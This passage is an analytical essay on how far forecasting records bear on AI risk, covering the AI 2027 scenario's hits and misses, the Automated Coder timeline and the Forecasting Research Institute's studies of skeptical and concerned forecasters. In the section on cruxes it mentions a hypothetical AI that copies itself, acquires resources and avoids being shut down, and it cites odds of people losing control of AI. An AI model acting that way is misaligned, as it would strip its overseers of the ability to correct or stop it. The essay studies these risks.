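The estimated pace depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the group first averaged within each category and then across categories. Averaging all 15 directly gives 0.75. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 0.7 to 0.9. It dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where progress had been slow, so the change in the list may explain part of the rise.

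The August assessment also lists clear misses. The scenario was most wrong about how prominent AI would become in the public's mind. It also has China merging its AI companies' efforts in mid-2026, and nothing like that seems to have happened. In the scenario, OpenBrain can protect itself against disgruntled employees and leading criminal hackers, but the group does not think Anthropic and OpenAI are secure against today's AI agents.

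Outsiders have reached similar conclusions. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) follows 53 of the scenario's predictions. In April it counted 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track; four as behind; 13 as emerging; and nine as not yet testable. One prediction came true about a year early, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview independently found thousands of unknown security flaws. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) had studied the scenario before publication and expected slower progress. A year later, it found many of the specific predictions "scarily close" to reality.

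This record is better than most people would have expected in April 2025, and Popper valued predictions that seemed far-fetched to rivals. But these predictions are about the period before the takeoff. Someone who thinks that AI will keep improving quickly but never improve itself explosively could have predicted the same revenues and test scores. The successes are therefore much stronger evidence for fast progress than for the jump to superintelligence within a year.

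The pace figure could also make the scenario harder to refute, because if events slow down, the group can lower the pace from 0.75 to 0.5 or 0.3 and keep the story. The group allows that events could instead be "veering off in a different direction entirely", but it hasn't said how low the pace would have to fall, or how many predictions would have to miss, before it concluded this.

Its forecasts are easier to pin down. The next milestone is an Automated Coder, which the group defines as AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for code. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, estimated in August 2026 that AI made these engineers twice as productive, and that the milestone requires a factor of 20. In his simple model the gain above 1 doubles every five months. It has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

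log₂ 19 × 5 ≈ 21 months

and so puts the milestone around May 2028. If the doubling time were ten months, it would be early 2030. His co-author Brendan gives a 60 per cent chance by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. If 2035 comes without an Automated Coder, Brendan will have a Brier score of 0.64 on the later forecast. That would count heavily against his model, though the other forecasters could still say that the takeoff was merely late.

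### Worried and unworried forecasters

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk of human extinction from AI, to find out whether any near-term event could settle the dispute (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other members of the effective altruism movement.

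The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, online and in video calls. The median skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. They had to estimate the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or an extreme collapse, such as the human population staying below one million for a million years.

| | Skeptics | Concerned |
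|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before the discussions | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after the discussions | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years, such as extinction or halving of the population | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

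All figures are medians. The skeptics had little influence on even the small change among the concerned participants. Three of the six who lowered their estimates said that politicians and the public had begun to give the danger more attention after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The two sides largely agree about whether very capable AI will exist, but they disagree about how soon it would far surpass people in every relevant area, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

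The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how informative a good crux was with an invented participant who puts the risk at 25 per cent. This person gives a reassuring event a 20 per cent chance of happening. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2 per cent, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7. The two possibilities have to average out to the present estimate:

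0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Skeptics said that a real demonstration would sway them more than theory had. The concerned participants would worry less if years of further progress produced no such AI. Even so, the median pair of opponents expected the answer to narrow their disagreement by only about 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

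Economic growth and progress on many AI abilities were not strong cruxes. This limits what anyone can conclude from Todd's results or the grades for *AI 2027*. In 2023 the skeptics already gave AI a 90 per cent chance of surpassing people at most cognitive work by 2100, so a skeptic can accept that AI reached 94 per cent on FrontierMath years early and still think extinction by 2100 extremely unlikely.

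The study was small, and the organisers chose people for their disagreement, so its medians don't show what experts in general believe. Its main result is also a forecast, because participants predicted how they would react to events by 2030, and they may change their minds more or less than they expect. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own members would change their views, which suggests that people rely on colleagues they trust as well as on events.

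### Does short-term accuracy favour either side?

One way to choose between the experts and the superforecasters is to compare how accurate their forecasts have been so far. The institute began collecting forecasts that allow this comparison in June 2022, when 169 people joined its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They made short- and long-term forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and could earn rewards for accuracy and for persuading others. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters, particularly about AI, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views. According to Longterm Wiki, the median expert gave AI a 3 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 per cent.

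By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute used them to look for a link between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk, as described in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, so their scores give no reason to prefer either group's view of extinction, though they disagreed widely about the long term. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but they underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology.

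On the AI questions alone, the experts did better than the superforecasters. Longterm Wiki reports that they gave an average probability of 24.6 per cent to the AI results that occurred, while the superforecasters gave 9.7 per cent. This suggests that the experts were better at judging how fast AI would improve, but only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, and a single surprise, such as much better language models, could affect several of them. Predicting test scores in 2025 is also very different from predicting extinction by 2100, because someone who correctly predicts that AI will improve quickly may still be wrong about what it will do.

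Karger and colleagues noticed that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, and do so more freely when they won't be embarrassed if they turn out to be wrong. That may be right, but someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it far surpasses humans would make the same kind of forecasts, so we can't tell from these forecasts which explanation is correct.

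### How far a good record reaches

A good record is a reason to trust someone's next forecast of the same kind over a similar period. Even within one field, skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. In an analysis of its forecasts up to 2024, the State of AI Report scored 75 per cent on what AI companies would do but 38 per cent on geopolitics and investment, with half credit for partly correct answers. Superforecasters, who were recognised for their accuracy on world events, underestimated progress in AI.

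AI systems now provide an example of the same limit. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test in which people and AI models forecast a wide range of events. In late 2025 superforecasters led the best AI systems by 0.017 Brier points, according to *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. By July 2026 several systems had probably caught up, as the institute reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Their scores are a good reason to consult these systems about next month's events, but few people would let them settle the probability that AI will destroy humanity. Success on the same questions is no better a reason to let superforecasters settle it.

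A forecasting record has some value beyond the range of forecasts it covers, because it can expose a bias that the forecaster should correct. Anyone who repeatedly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did should now expect faster progress and take early dates for human-level AI more seriously. A record can also show that extreme confidence is unjustified. The researchers whose median date for solving a famous mathematical problem now looks about 28 years too late have reason to distrust any similar estimate of when AI will surpass them at research.

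Anyone who uses a forecaster's short-term record to judge their forecasts about superintelligence has to assume that whatever made the forecaster accurate will still matter after AI has overtaken people. Past forecasts can't support that assumption, because they all concern a world in which AI hasn't overtaken people. Karger and colleagues also accept that even skilled forecasters may have little ability to predict rare or unprecedented events.

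Small probabilities make forecasts even harder to test. At the start of 2026, Cotra gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year, 5 per cent that an AI would outperform the best human expert in every field, and 0.5 per cent that people would irrecoverably lose control of AI. These are good forecasts, with definitions and a deadline. But suppose she gave 5 per cent to expert-beating AI every year and a critic gave 0.1 per cent. Each year without such an AI would favour the critic's forecast by a factor of only 0.999 / 0.95, about 1.05. It would take 46 such years to favour the critic's forecasts by 10 to 1.

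Forecasters can learn more from milestones close to the disputed step. Cotra defines almost full automation as the point at which the leading company could dismiss its entire technical staff and its progress would slow by less than a quarter. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that superintelligence would follow full automation of coding within about a year, while his colleague Eli Lifland's was about two years. If the gap turns out to be ten years, both will have been badly wrong about the takeoff, even if they predicted OpenAI's revenue accurately.
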